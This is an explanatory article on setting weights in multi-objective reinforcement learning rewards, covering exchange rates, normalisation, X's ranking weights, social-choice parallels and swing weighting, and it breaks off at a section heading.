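# Choosing weights for multi-objective rewards, with Pareto fronts and constraints as alternatives

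## Weighted-sum rewards and what a weight means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act, guided only by a numerical reward. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, and training is a search for the policy that produces the most reward over time.

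Most practical tasks have several objectives and no obvious single score. A reservoir operator wants hydroelectric power, water for the farms downstream and no floods, and more of one often means less of another. The common solution is to define a reward for each objective, multiply each reward by a weight and train the agent on the total. Someone then has to choose the weights. Alternatively, an engineer can compute the best available compromises and then pick among them, or replace some of the weights with limits on the objectives, stated in their natural units.

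The standard definitions are in Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. The expected return of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average,

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E denotes an average over chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With several objectives each r is a vector, a list with one reward for each objective, and V becomes a list too. This has an awkward consequence. Any two numbers have an order, but two lists may have none, because one policy can be ahead on the first objective and behind on the second.

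To rank the policies anyway, a designer needs a scalarisation, a function that turns the list into a single number. The weighted sum is the simplest one:

w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.

The multipliers w₁ to wₙ are the nominal weights. If one policy is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one, it dominates the other and scores higher under any positive weights. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the outcomes of all such policies form the Pareto front. Weights matter for choosing among Pareto-optimal policies.

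### Four policies for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can follow any of four policies, and the faster ones use more energy. The reward is deliveries minus w times kilowatt-hours (kWh), so deliveries have a weight of 1. The last three columns give the reward for three values of w.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Energy, kWh per hour | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 3 | Reward at w = 5 |
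|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | **15** | 5 | −5 |
| B | 17 | 3 | 14 | **8** | 2 |
| C | 11.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 | **3** |

Each step down the table gives up deliveries and saves energy, so none of the four policies dominates another and all are Pareto-optimal. Which one earns the highest reward depends on w. A earns more than B when 20 − 5w > 17 − 3w, which means w < 1.5. B earns more than D when 17 − 3w > 8 − w, which means w < 4.5. An agent that maximises this reward therefore ends up with A when w is below 1.5, B when it is between 1.5 and 4.5, and D when it is above 4.5. No weight makes C the best policy, because of the shape of the Pareto front.

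### A ratio of weights is an exchange rate

Take two objectives and ask which changes leave the weighted sum where it was. If the first objective changes by Δ₁ and the second by Δ₂, the total stays the same when w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ = 0, that is, when

Δ₁ / Δ₂ = −w₂ / w₁.

Losing one unit of the second objective is thus as bad as losing w₂/w₁ units of the first. That ratio is an exchange rate, which for the robot is w deliveries per kWh. At w = 3, one kWh is worth three deliveries, no matter how many deliveries the robot is already making or how much energy it is using. Multiplying both weights by ten changes nothing, because the ratio stays the same.

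Roijers and colleagues, like many authors, scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The robot's w = 3 then becomes 0.25 for deliveries and 0.75 for energy. The ratio between these weights depends on the units, and with energy in watt-hours, the same preference would need a ratio of energy to deliveries a thousand times smaller. The weights therefore don't show that energy is three times as important as deliveries, or that it makes up three quarters of what the designer cares about. In their survey, Roijers and colleagues write in one place that each weight quantifies an objective's relative importance, and in another that it specifies how much one unit of the objective adds to the total. Only the second description follows from the mathematics.

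The same confusion occurs in composite indicators, the weighted averages used to rank countries or universities. According to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), practitioners know that weights in a linear sum cannot measure importance, yet they elicit them as if they could. Such weights measure substitutability, which is how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another.

The robot's switch points are also exchange rates, but its environment determines them, not the designer. Moving from B to A uses 2 more kWh and yields 3 more deliveries, or 1.5 per kWh. Moving from D to B uses 2 more kWh and yields 9 more deliveries, or 4.5 per kWh. The weight w is the minimum number of extra deliveries the designer requires per extra kWh, so the agent uses the extra energy whenever a move yields more than w. Leaving an objective out of the reward gives it a weight of zero, and with w = 0 the robot ignores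 how much electricity it uses.

Reading weights as exchange rates can reveal flaws in reward functions that people have used. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine reward functions from published work on self-driving cars that allowed this calculation. It compared the scores for a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher score.

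For the other two they could work out the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. This is the exchange-rate calculation with probability added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completed trip of 10 km scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −90. Driving then breaks even at nine completed trips for each crash, or 95 km per collision. Of the nine real reward functions, even the most cautious would have scored a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 above staying parked. Presumably no designer thought that risk acceptable, but the ratio they set between the collision penalty and the reward for progress determined how much crash risk the reward function allowed.

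Knox and colleagues discuss a defence of low collision penalties. With a realistic penalty, a beginner agent may correctly learn that staying still is better than driving at its current skill, and never move again. They propose keeping the realistic penalty in the true reward, but training with a smaller, temporary penalty that grows towards it as the driving improves. A single weight often has to both express what the designer wants and help the agent learn, which are different purposes.

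### Guess, train, look, guess again

Most designers choose their weights by trial and error. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this process for the reservoir. An engineer assigns a large penalty to a flood, a reward to power output and a smaller penalty to every time step with too little water for irrigation, then runs the learning algorithm and looks at the resulting policy. If the behaviour disappoints, the engineer changes the numbers and trains again, repeating this until the result is acceptable. A three-page version, *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), explicitly describes this loop as tuning the weights of a predefined sum.

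There is decent evidence that people choose reward weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked researchers in autonomous driving how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error. In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They also watched 30 experts design rewards for a small grid world where the agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53 per cent of the experts settled on rewards whose best policy departed significantly from the task. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly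 to experts scoring each situation on its own merits, when the algorithm maximises the sum over time. The failure rate is more worrying for tasks that involve trade-offs, because the grid world had only one true objective and so required none.

Language models have since taken over some of this trial and error, which makes the process faster but otherwise leaves it the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes the reward as code, trains policies on it and revises the code based on the results. In one run of a system called Eureka, the model wrote eight candidate rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka kept the best and sent it back to the model for revision. Across the systems compared, further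 rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, so later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

### Five objections to guessing

Hayes and colleagues make five objections to this approach. Some are stronger than others, and some apply more to guessing the weights than to using them.

Hayes and colleagues begin with the search for weights, which they call semi-blind. The engineer tries a few of infinitely many weightings and stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be arbitrarily far from the best one. Suppose the robot's designer starts at w = 1, gets A, finds the electricity bill too high, jumps to w = 5 and gets D. Eight deliveries an hour for 1 kWh seems acceptable, so the designer stops, without learning that another 2 kWh would have allowed nine more deliveries. With two objectives, a few extra runs would fix this, but with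 five there are four independent ratios, and trying ten values for each would take 10,000 rounds of training. As a real example, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly, with acceptable results. The second examined policies from several scalarisations, and some of those policies were better than any in the first.

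The broadest objection to weighted sums is that they leave the engineer to make decisions that belong to others. A region's government should decide how much flooding to risk for the sake of its farms, but the engineer who sets the weights has already decided. The engineer can't simply follow the government's instructions either, because weights don't translate simply into outcomes. An operator who wants twice the power output won't get it by doubling the weight on power. In the robot example, doubling w from 1 to 2 cuts energy use from 5 kWh to 3, but doubling it again to 4 has no effect. The engineer could ask the government for the exchange rate between objectives, but Roijers and colleagues doubt that this works well, because it requires people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs and decision analysts have long found that people choose more easily among actual alternatives. For example,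 a committee may agree on which of three railway plans to build even if it can't agree on the value of a beautiful view in euros.

Keeping objectives separate also makes an agent's decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. An agent that has learned only the total value can report that swerving would have scored 3.451 less, which does not explain the choice. With separate values, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then tell whether the robot had misjudged the risk to the dog or given it too much weight. This is a good argument for estimating each objective separately, but a weaker one against weighted sums, because an engineer can train on the total and still record each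 component separately.

The fourth objection goes deeper, because better guessing cannot meet it. Some preferences don't fit any weighted sum. Imagine that the robot's charging point supplies at most 2 kWh per hour. The best policy is now C, with 11.5 deliveries, and C is the one policy that no value of w will ever select. Roijers and colleagues have a mining company with a similar problem: it can dig at a site with one mineral, at a site with another, or at a poorer site with both, and it prefers the poorer site because that keeps two groups of clients partly satisfied. If the third site is poor enough, no pair of prices makes it the winner. Strict priorities are another case. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that no scalar value can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on the first objective, however small, outranks every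 gain on the second. (Among four fixed policies a large enough weight would imitate one. Over a continuous range of outcomes nothing does.)

A weighted sum of averages also does not reflect how outcomes vary from one occasion to the next. Hayes and colleagues compare a commuter with flexible hours, who cares only about the average journey time, with one whose employer fines them for every late arrival. The second commuter would accept a route that is slower on average but never makes them late.

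Standard algorithms rely on rewards adding up over time, so a designer with such preferences can't simply replace the sum with a non-linear formula, whose scores don't add up. Roijers and colleagues give a small example with a target of 3 units on each of two objectives and a penalty for falling short, mostly on whichever objective is further behind. The agent earns 3 units of the second objective at one step and 3 units of the first at the next, so over the whole episode it hits the target exactly and its penalty is zero. Scored separately, each step falls 3 units short on one objective, for a combined penalty of 3.03. An algorithm that adds up step-by-step scores would therefore optimize something other than the penalty for the whole episode.

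Lastly, the weights may need to change when people's priorities or prices do. An agent that has seen only the total at w = 2 lacks the information it would need at w = 5, so a new electricity tariff means new training. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that learns over a long life and receives the rewards separately can learn about all of them, including those that currently matter little, and adapt almost immediately when priorities change.

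### When one number is enough

Some researchers think none of this requires special methods. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In a later paper, Sutton, Silver, Singh and Precup wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", a claim that Vamplew and colleagues quote and dispute.

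For a weighted sum with known weights, they are right, and the proof is one line:

w·E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …].

Weighting the total rewards and adding them gives the same result as weighting and adding the rewards at each step, then summing over the steps. An engineer can therefore combine the rewards into one number at every step and use any standard algorithm, and the policy that is best for this combined reward also maximizes the weighted sum of the totals. Roijers and colleagues note that at least one of the best policies always picks a fixed action in each state, without randomness or memory.

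This reasoning assumes that the exchange rate is known and constant, meaning that the tenth kWh is worth as many deliveries as the first and that the rate is the same tomorrow as today. Goods on an open market come close to meeting these conditions, at least for a while. In another version of the mining example, the objectives are kilos of different minerals, the weights are prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the value of the haul. The robot's exchange rate could also come from prices. If a delivery earns 10 cents and a kWh costs 30, then w is 3 and the answer is B. The engineer doesn't have to guess the weight or make a decision that belongs to someone else. If the tariff changes every hour, the rate is still known at each moment but is no longer constant, so an agent trained at w = 3 will sometimes follow the wrong policy.

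How widely prices apply beyond such cases is a matter of judgement. Knox and colleagues found no principled method in use for weighing terms with different units. They suggest converting all the terms to money, and were surprised at how often a figure already exists. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. But when they tried to write a term for obeying traffic law, the consequences of breaking it included fines, hours lost in court and possibly time in prison, with no obvious rate for converting one into another.

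## Why equal importance depends on the scale chosen

A designer with no opinion on how many deliveries a kWh is worth may give both objectives a weight of 1 to stay neutral. The robot's behavior then depends on whether the engineer records energy in kilowatt-hours, megajoules (1 kWh is 3.6 MJ) or hundreds of watt-hours (1 kWh is 10 of them). The table shows deliveries minus energy in each unit, with both weights set to 1.

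| Policy | Energy in kWh | Energy in MJ | Energy in hundreds of Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **15** | 2 | −30 |
| B | 14 | **6.2** | −13 |
| C | 9.5 | 4.3 | −8.5 |
| D | 7 | 4.4 | **−2** |

The best policy is A when energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, B in megajoules and D in hundreds of watt-hours, although the robot, its policies and the two weights are the same. The columns correspond to exchange rates of 1, 3.6 and 10 deliveries per kWh, and none of the three energy units is more neutral than the others.

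Multiplying an objective by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying its weight by c:

w₂ × (cV₂) = (cw₂) × V₂.

Adding a constant k to an objective's return changes nothing, because w₂(V₂ + k) = w₂V₂ + w₂k and the extra term is the same for every policy. If the company charges the depot's lighting, say 2 kWh per hour, to the robot's account, every policy loses 2w and the ranking stays as it was. (A constant added to the reward at every step is a different matter if some policies lead to longer episodes than others, because a longer episode collects it more often.)

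### Four meanings of "equal"

The usual remedy is normalisation: divide each objective by some measure of its own size, then add the results with equal weights. The units drop out, because energy in megajoules comes with a divisor that is also 3.6 times larger. Many normalisation formulas first subtract something, such as the minimum or the average, but that only adds a constant. The divisors do all the work. If s₁ is the divisor for deliveries and s₂ the divisor for energy, equal weights after normalisation amount to

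w = s₁ / s₂.

Anyone who picks a normalisation therefore also picks an exchange rate between the objectives, perhaps without checking what it is. Four common normalisations imply the following rates for the robot.

| Meaning of "equal" | Divisor for each objective | w over A to D | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | highest value minus lowest value | 12 / 4 = 3 | B |
| Equal standard deviation | standard deviation across the policies | 4.67 / 1.48 = 3.2 | B |
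| Equal average contribution | average value | 14.1 / 2.75 = 5.1 | D |
| Equal distance from a reference policy (here C) | gap between C and the best value | 8.5 / 1 = 8.5 | D |

Equal range is the easiest to explain. Deliveries run from 8 to 20 and energy from 1 to 5. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes a move from the worst level to the best count the same on either. The weakness of equal range is that the scaling depends only on the two most extreme values of each objective.

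The standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average, uses all the policies. In composite indicators, two variables can both range from 0 to 1 even though one of them barely varies across most cases, and that variable then has little effect on the ranking, almost whatever its weight. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo (2011), in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, consider the standard deviation less prone to this problem than the range. But the standard deviation depends on how often each case occurs. If the designer computes it from a log in which B and C each appear 30 times as often as A or D, the implied w rises from 3.2 to 4.7 and the best policy becomes D, although the four policies are the same and the range would still give a w of 3.

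Equal average contribution means that each weighted objective adds the same amount to the total on average. The weights are easy to compute from logs, and the method works for objectives with no obvious maximum. But adding a constant to an objective changes its average, though not its range or standard deviation. For example, the depot's lighting uses 2 kWh whatever the robot does, so including it in the robot's energy use should not affect which policy is best. Yet including it raises average energy use from 2.75 to 4.75 kWh, which lowers w from 5.1 to 3.0 and changes the best policy from D to B.

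A reference policy ties the scale to something people know, such as how the robot behaves today. Each objective is then divided by the largest possible gain over that policy. If the robot currently follows C, the possible gains are 8.5 deliveries and 1 kWh, which implies w = 8.5. If it follows B, they are 3 deliveries and 2 kWh, which implies w = 1.5 and an exact tie between A and B. If it follows D, there is nothing left to gain on energy, and the formula divides by zero. Two companies with identical robots and aims could therefore reach different policies because they started from different ones.

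*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method. It learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations and divides it by the absolute return of a policy that imitates that expert. Because the divisor is based on a single return rather than a difference between returns, it depends on where zero lies, as an average does. This matters less for *MORAL* than it would for the robot's designer, because *MORAL* doesn't then weight the rewards equally. It learns the weights from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and normalises the rewards so that one with very large values can't make a single choice rule out most of the possible weights.

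### A policy that nobody would choose

Suppose an engineer adds a fifth policy, F, which always drives at full speed and makes 22 deliveries an hour using 15 kWh. Compared with A, it uses 10 kWh more to make 2 more deliveries, so it is the best policy only if w is below 0.2, a rate nobody involved would accept.

Adding F changes which policy is best, even though the robot will never follow F. Deliveries now range from 8 to 22 and energy from 1 to 15. Both ranges are 14, so equal weights imply w = 1 instead of 3. The best policy switches from B to A, which raises the robot's electricity use by two thirds.

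The other normalisations don't reliably protect the designer from outliers like F. With F in the set, the ratio of standard deviations drops from 3.2 to 1.03, which also selects A. The rate from equal average contribution falls from 5.1 to 3.0, which changes the choice from D to B. The rate from the comparison with C rises from 8.5 to 10.5 and still selects D, but only because every rate above 4.5 does. Such outliers are probably common in practice, because an algorithm that updates its ranges during training has to handle a new one whenever the agent tries something extreme.

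Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, distinguishes a local scale, which runs from the worst to the best of the available options, from a global scale, whose endpoints come from the decision-maker's experience, aspirations or imagination. If three televisions cost $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200, the cheapest gets 10 points and the most expensive gets 0 on a local scale from 0 to 10. On a global scale running from 0 points at $6,000 to 10 at $4,000, the cheapest gets 4.75 and the most expensive gets 4.

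Giving ten points for a $150 difference can badly distort a decision. In another of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and divides the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On local scales the cheapest car wins comfortably, even though it saves at most $200 and the other two are at least as good on every other attribute.

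In principle the buyer can correct for this by multiplying an attribute's weight by r/R when its range changes from R to r. For the robot, F stretches the energy range from 4 to 14 and the delivery range from 12 to 14. If the weights were equal before F, the designer would have to make the weight on rescaled energy three times the weight on rescaled deliveries to keep the rate at three deliveries per kWh. People seldom adjust their weights fully. Monat reviews eight studies of this, and in the two that report an average, people scored about 0.34 on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment.

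Monat's remedy is to fix the scales globally and leave the weights alone. If the designer decides that deliveries run from 0 to 24 and energy from 0 to 6 kWh, then w = 24/6 = 4, the choice is B, and adding F no longer changes it. But the designer could as reasonably have chosen 0 to 30 deliveries, because that is how many orders come in at peak times, and 0 to 5 kWh, because that is what the battery usually supplies. Then w = 6 and the choice is D. Fixed ranges keep the exchange rate stable but don't make it right, so the endpoints need as much justification as a weight would.

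Monat also holds that with global scales, people can simply judge importance without being asked about ranges, which seems too optimistic. Equal weights on the first pair of scales are correct only if cutting energy use from 6 kWh to 0 is worth as much to the company as raising deliveries from 0 to 24, and someone who calls energy and deliveries "equally important" may never have considered either change. Swing weighting has people make that comparison directly.

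Another approach is to ignore the size of the differences between options. Saltelli and colleagues describe a method, dating back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, that compares options in pairs. For each objective, the option that is ahead gets the whole weight, however small its lead. The method needs no normalisation, and Saltelli and colleagues consider its weights true measures of importance. With only two objectives, though, it is of little help to the robot's designer. Under equal weights, every pair among A to D ties, because one policy is always ahead on deliveries and the other on energy. With slightly more weight on deliveries, A beats all the others (or F does, if F is in the set), and with slightly more on energy, D does, so B, the compromise, never wins outright.

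### How Twitter set its engagement weights

At least one very large system started with weights that made each term contribute equally on average. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that selects posts for its users' timelines. For each post, a model predicts the probability that the viewer will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks posts by the total. This is the same arithmetic as a weighted-sum reward, although no agent learns by trial and error at this step.

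Twitter's engineers explained the weights in the README, the file of notes that accompanies published code. They originally set the weights so that "each weighted engagement probability contributes a near-equal amount to the score", according to a third-party site, *Engagement Weight Calculator*, which quotes the README. They then adjusted the weights periodically to improve the platform's metrics. The site lists the March 2023 values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author responds to, and −369 for a report.

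Under the original rule, a rare action gets a large weight because a small probability needs a large multiplier to contribute as much as a big one. A reply would get 27 times the weight of a like if viewers liked posts 27 times as often as they replied. But by the time of publication, the engineers had adjusted the weights for other reasons. An outsider who sees 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like can't tell how much of the ratio comes from the rarity of replies and how much from Twitter wanting more of them.

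The weights were not in the code itself. Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter stores them separately because it changes them often, and that it had already updated the published list once since the release. By his account, no major platform had made such a formula public before. A large code update in 2025 also omitted the weights, along with thresholds, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Bekavac and Mayer traced the code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where the running system depends on something that X had not released.

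X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"). Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* also describes the release, which left out the systems that use X's language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. A marketing firm's post, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), lists the new weights. A like still has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply has dropped to 5. Copying a link has a weight of 20 and a report −234. A reply now counts 10 times as much as a like, down from 27 times.

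The firm's post and a personal blog, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, both mention a comment beside the weights in which X's programmers explain that the numbers reflect how often people take each action as well as how much X values it. These are informal readings of the code, but they agree with each other and with the 2023 README. The blog also points out that the formula applies the weights to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to the likes or reports a post has already received, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong.

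That correction is sound, but the programmers' reason for choosing a weight doesn't change its effect on the sum. If a viewer is a tenth of a percentage point more likely to report one post than another, the first post needs a probability of a like that is 46.8 percentage points higher for the two posts to score the same. The exchange rate is 468 expected likes per expected report, whether X chose it because reports are serious or because they are rare. A designer who weights rare events heavily enough to visibly affect the score is also deciding how much each of them is worth.

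Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* is an unofficial account of the later changes by an ordinary user who read each release with the help of a language model. It reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in late autumn, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 and the weight on a copied link stayed at 20. One expected "not interested" therefore went from cancelling 86 expected likes to cancelling 79, but from cancelling 2.2 expected copied links to cancelling 2.8. Mick concludes that the action now counts more against a post, which is true relative to copied links but not relative to likes.

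Equal average contribution has a further drawback in a ranking, because the order of a feed depends on how the terms differ between posts, which an average doesn't measure. If every post had the same probability of a like, likes would make up a good part of every score without moving any post up or down. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) offers some evidence for looking beyond averages. It derived weights from data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, and the weights that took variance into account gave users more value than weights that ignored it. The variance-aware weights also reduced misinformation, which was not part of the definition of value.

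### Equal say for people and for moral theories

Economists and philosophers have studied the same problem for much longer, with people in place of objectives. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi considered a group whose members each rank gambles consistently enough that a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, can describe their preferences. If the group's own ranking is equally consistent, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

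Harsanyi's theorem is a strong argument for adding utilities, but it does not determine the weights. A person's preferences fix their utility function only up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten therefore describes the same preferences, but makes that person count ten times as much in an unweighted sum. Harsanyi believed that people can compare their satisfactions by imagining themselves in one another's position, and that these comparisons provide a common scale. Others have tried to derive a scale from the preferences themselves.

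*Relative Utilitarianism* (Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, 1999) gives each person's best alternative a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, then adds the utilities across people. It derives this rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable demands. The rule is range normalisation, with the same merits and weakness. Suppose the delivery company has a dispatcher who cares only about deliveries and an energy manager who cares only about electricity. Over A to D, the totals are 1 for A, 1.25 for B, 1.04 for C and 1 for D, so the group chooses B. Adding F changes the totals to 1.57 for A and 1.5 for B, so the group chooses A. The dispatcher can therefore get A by proposing F, even if the energy manager would never accept F.

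William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend dividing by the standard deviation instead, in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). They want every party to have an equal say, and dividing by the range can prevent that. If someone finds one alternative catastrophic and has moderate preferences among the rest, the catastrophe takes up nearly all of their range, which leaves them little influence on the choices that actually come up. Dividing by the standard deviation takes every alternative into account, but someone must decide how much each one counts. That decision can change the result substantially, as in the robot's log with its 30 copies of B and C.

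MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply their method to moral theories as well as to people. Someone who is unsure which theory is right might multiply each theory's score for an action by their confidence in the theory and add up the results, but the scores of different theories have no common unit. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents on simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which someone has to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The agents' choices changed with the scale of each theory's scores.

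Suppose an agent has 60 per cent confidence in a theory that scores −1 for each death, and 40 per cent in a theory that only forbids pushing people. Pushing one person to their death saves five, a net gain of 4 lives, which adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the expected score for pushing. If the second theory scores a push at −1, this subtracts 0.4 and the agent pushes. If it scores a push at −10, this subtracts 4 and the agent doesn't. Because the second theory only forbids pushing, it gives no reason to choose −1 over −10 or the reverse.

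In response, Ecoffet and Lehman tested voting systems. In one of them, each theory has a limited number of votes to use over an episode, so multiplying all its scores by ten gives it no extra influence. The drawback is that when the outcome depends on a single decision, a theory with a great deal at stake has no more votes to cast than one for which the decision hardly matters.

Every kind of equal say is open to a similar complaint. If one neighbour would mildly prefer the music off and another needs quiet to recover from an operation, range normalisation puts both preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 and hides how much stronger the second one is. Defenders can answer that nobody can reliably measure that difference, and that equal treatment is fair when no one can. This is a reasonable answer when the preferences belong to people, and it is roughly the argument for one person, one vote. It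 doesn't apply to the robot, because fairness isn't owed to deliveries or kilowatt-hours, and the company that pays for both may reasonably care far more about one than the other.

### Dawes's case for equal weights

The best-known practical defence of equal weights is Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which reviewed studies that used several measurements to predict an outcome, such as a student's success in graduate school or a psychiatric diagnosis. Experts supplied the measurements and said whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Researchers then standardised the measurements by dividing each by its standard deviation, and added them with equal weights. These sums predicted better than the experts' own overall judgements. On new cases, they often did about as well as weights fitted to data, because fitted weights pick up chance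 patterns in a small sample.

They also do well because changing the weights makes little difference when the variables rise and fall together. Take two standardised variables with a correlation of ρ, and compare the total under weights of 1 and 1 with the total under weights of 3 and 1. The correlation between the two totals is

4 × √((1 + ρ) / (20 + 12ρ)).

At ρ = 0.5, which is plausible for two test scores, this is 0.96, so the two sets of weights rank people almost identically. The choice of weights matters much more when objectives conflict. Across A to D, the correlation between deliveries and energy saved is −0.96, and the formula gives 0.26.

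Dawes could also use students' actual results to test whether a sum with equal weights predicted their success better than an expert did. The robot's designer has no such outcome to test against, because the weights are part of the definition of doing well. Dawes's findings are a good reason to use equal weights for several imperfect measurements of one thing, such as three sensor readings of how smoothly the robot drives, but they give no reason to weigh smoothness and speed equally.

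## Setting weights by asking about trade-offs

No scale can determine how many deliveries a kWh is worth, so someone has to decide. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make difficult choices, have studied how to ask for these judgements since the 1970s. They ask for a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another. In a weighted sum, this is the exchange rate between the two objectives.

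### Four ways to ask

The obvious way to set weights, asking people how important each objective is, relies on a question with no definite meaning. In a direct importance rating, people rank the objectives, give the top one 100 points and score the rest in proportion. (A well-known version called SMART starts by giving the least important objective 10.) Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, point out that importance weights have no mathematical definition. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job-seeker who says that salary matters most, yet would not accept an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. The job-seeker's statement is sincere but leaves out how much salary is at stake.

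Swing weighting asks about specific changes instead. For the robot it goes like this:

1. Write down the worst and best level of each objective. Over policies A to D, these are 8 and 20 deliveries, and 5 and 1 kWh.
2. Imagine a policy with the worst level of both, 8 deliveries on 5 kWh, and decide which objective to move to its best level first. The designer picks deliveries, so the swing from 8 to 20 scores 100.
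3. Score the other swing against it. Suppose the designer thinks that saving 4 kWh is worth 40 per cent as much as making 12 more deliveries. It scores 40.
4. Divide each score by the size of its swing. A delivery is worth 100/12 = 8.33 points and a kWh is worth 40/4 = 10, so w = 10/8.33 = 1.2 deliveries per kWh.

At this rate A earns 14 and B earns 13.4, with C and D well behind, so the robot follows A. The lead is narrow, so it helps to know which answers would change the result. An energy score of s gives w = 0.03s, so the robot follows A for any score below 50, B between 50 and 150, and D above 150. A designer who can't decide between 30 and 45 doesn't need to, because both lead to A, but one who can't decide between 40 and 60 has to think harder about whether saving 4 kWh is worth more than six deliveries.

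Trade-off questions, also known as indifference questions, don't use points. The analyst describes one policy completely, leaves a blank in another and asks what would make the two equally good. For example, if one policy makes 20 deliveries on 5 kWh, how many would a policy that uses 1 kWh have to make? If the designer says 15, then saving 4 kWh is worth five deliveries and w is 1.25. The answer gives the exchange rate directly, and asking again at another energy level tests whether the rate is constant. If the designer would want 19 deliveries from a policy that uses 3 kWh, the first 2 kWh saved are worth one delivery and the next 2 are worth four, which no single weight can express. But these questions are hard to answer. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, describe them as "sometimes complex, often difficult to understand,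 and seldom realistic".

Pricing out gives every objective a value in money. If a delivery is worth 25 cents to the company and a kWh is worth 30 cents, then w is 1.2. Each new objective needs only one more price, and people outside the project can check the prices against bills and contracts. Where there is no market price, the analyst has to ask what people would pay, and their answers often vary little with the size of the benefit. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) cites a survey in which people would pay only 20 per cent more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller reduction is worth $100 and the larger one $120, the price per unit of risk is $25 for the smaller and $10 for the larger, and a designer who needs one weight has no good reason to prefer either.

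### When the range changes

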